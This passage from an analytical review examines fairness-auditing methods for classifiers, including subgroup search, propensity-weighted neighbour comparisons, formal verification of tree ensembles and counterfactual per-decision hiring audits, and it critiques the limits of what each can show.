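Using groups of about half the population, the method found that a model trained on the Adult data predicted a high income for 4% of unmarried people and 44% of married people. In the COMPAS data, it found a 45-point disadvantage for people who had more than three prior offences or were 25 or younger. Bajaj and colleagues call such results solid evidence that a model is unfair.

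That conclusion doesn't follow, because the experiments treated every attribute as potentially discriminatory. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores above 70 on a test, and scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100. It admits nobody from the lower half and 60% of the upper half. The method would report a 60-point disadvantage for low scorers, which is larger than either result above. Any useful model treats some people much better than others. The search would be more informative if the auditor searched only over attributes that nobody accepts as a reason for treating people differently, or searched within strata.

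### Comparing people with similar attributes

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, first estimate a gap around each individual and then use a tree to describe who has the largest gaps. For each woman with an unfavourable outcome, they find the 15 people with the most similar attributes and compare the women and men among them. To make the men more comparable, they weight each man by

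$$w=\frac{e}{1-e},$$

where $e$ is his propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with his attributes is a woman. Men whose attributes are more typical of women therefore count for more.

In their example, four of the seven women and three of the eight men nearby have low incomes, a gap of 20 points. If the five high-income men each have a propensity score of 0.8 and the three low-income men each have 0.5, their weights are 4 and 1. The men's low-income rate then falls from 38% to 3/23, or 13%, and the gap grows to 44 points. If the five high-income men instead had scores of zero, they would not count, and the gap would be 43 points in women's favour.

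With so few neighbours, the estimate for one person has a margin of error of around 50 points, even before weighting. The tree's estimates are more reliable because each leaf averages over many people. In the Adult data, the tree showed an average disadvantage of 20.2 points for women who were single, divorced, separated or widowed, and 27.4 points for the women in this group who had clerical jobs. Married women had an average advantage of 1.2 points.

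Qureshi and colleagues suggest that courts could use the difference by marital status as evidence of discrimination, since marriage should not affect income. But they also use marital status to estimate the propensity scores, which treats it as a legitimate difference to adjust for. They acknowledge that a remaining gap can come from attributes missing from the analysis. An investigator can use the method to find a group worth examining, but the Adult data don't show how employers set the incomes they record.

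### Proving that sex cannot change a decision

Statistical tests cover only the people in the data. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, prove statements about every possible applicant. They define *causal discrimination* as a change in the prediction when only protected attributes change. A model $f$ is free of it for a set of applicants if, for each applicant $x$ in the set,

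$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every }z\text{ that differs from }x\text{ only in protected attributes.}$$

Proof is possible because each leaf covers a box of attribute values, such as salaries above $4,000 and ages under 40. In a forest, everyone who reaches the same leaf in every tree gets the same decision. The method first marks every box where changing sex might change the decision, though it may also mark some where it would not. It then searches for simple conditions that avoid every marked box, starting with single tests and combining those that are not enough alone. For example, a condition might guarantee that sex cannot affect the decision for anyone who earns more than $4,000 a month.

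Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of 13 trees, each with up to six levels, and stopped the search after six rounds. The table shows the share of records without a guarantee.

| Data | Real test records | Randomly generated records | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6% | 23.5% | About 30 minutes |
| German credit | 41.5% | 57.1% | 5 minutes |
| Health insurance claims | 2.0% | 25.9% | 13 seconds |

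The method can mark too many boxes, so a missing guarantee does not prove discrimination. The random records include combinations of attributes that few or no real people have, which may be why more of them lack a guarantee.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents a method for estimating what share of all possible inputs would get a different answer if the protected attributes changed. The running time grows exponentially with the size of the forest. In the paper's example, three trees with three, four and two leaves already allow 24 combinations of leaves. Thirteen trees with 64 leaves each would allow up to $64^{13}$, or about $3\times10^{23}$, although many of these combinations would be contradictory. The method provides a lower and an upper bound at any point, so an auditor can stop early and still have a usable result. However,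 the bounds cover all possible inputs, some of which may be much rarer among real applicants than others.

Every group-blind tree passes this kind of verification, just as it passes the twin test for direct discrimination. The university's programme-only tree would get a perfect result even though it carries forward 3.6 points of bias. An auditor could add relationship status to the list of protected attributes, but the proof would then also cover impossible applicants, such as unmarried husbands.

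### Auditing hiring decisions one at a time

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must report selection rates by group and the ratios between them, which are averages and do not identify the decisions that produced a gap. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method that examines each decision. It changes an applicant's protected attributes and close proxies to the values of the favoured group, keeps the qualifications fixed, and scores the applicant again:

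$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x').$$

Here $s(x)$ is the original score and $s(x')$ is the new one. The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off.

Barach tested the method on the Adult and COMPAS data, not on an employer's system, and treated a high income in the Adult data as the equivalent of advancing to the next stage of hiring. The 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest included 55% of the applicants whom the protected attributes had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. Ranking by the size of $\Delta$ also identified flipped decisions with an AUC of 0.963. But the test defines a harmful decision as one that flips when the protected attributes change, and $\Delta$ is calculated from the same two scores that determine whether a decision flips. The high figures therefore show that the ranking is efficient but provide little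 evidence about whether it finds discrimination in the wider sense.

One result also seems inconsistent with the method. The favoured group's scores shifted by an average of +7.5 points in the Adult data, but people who already have the favoured values should have a shift of zero. The published figure may be measured from a different baseline.

Correcting the flagged decisions raised the ratio of selection rates, but not to the legal standard. According to Barach, the remaining gap comes from the attributes classed as qualifications, which in the Adult data are education, weekly hours and type of employer. These still carry information about sex, race and age. If the law accepts them as explanatory, they explain some of the remaining gap, and an employer has no reason to remove that part. The audit cannot separate that part from past bias that the model learned through the same three attributes.
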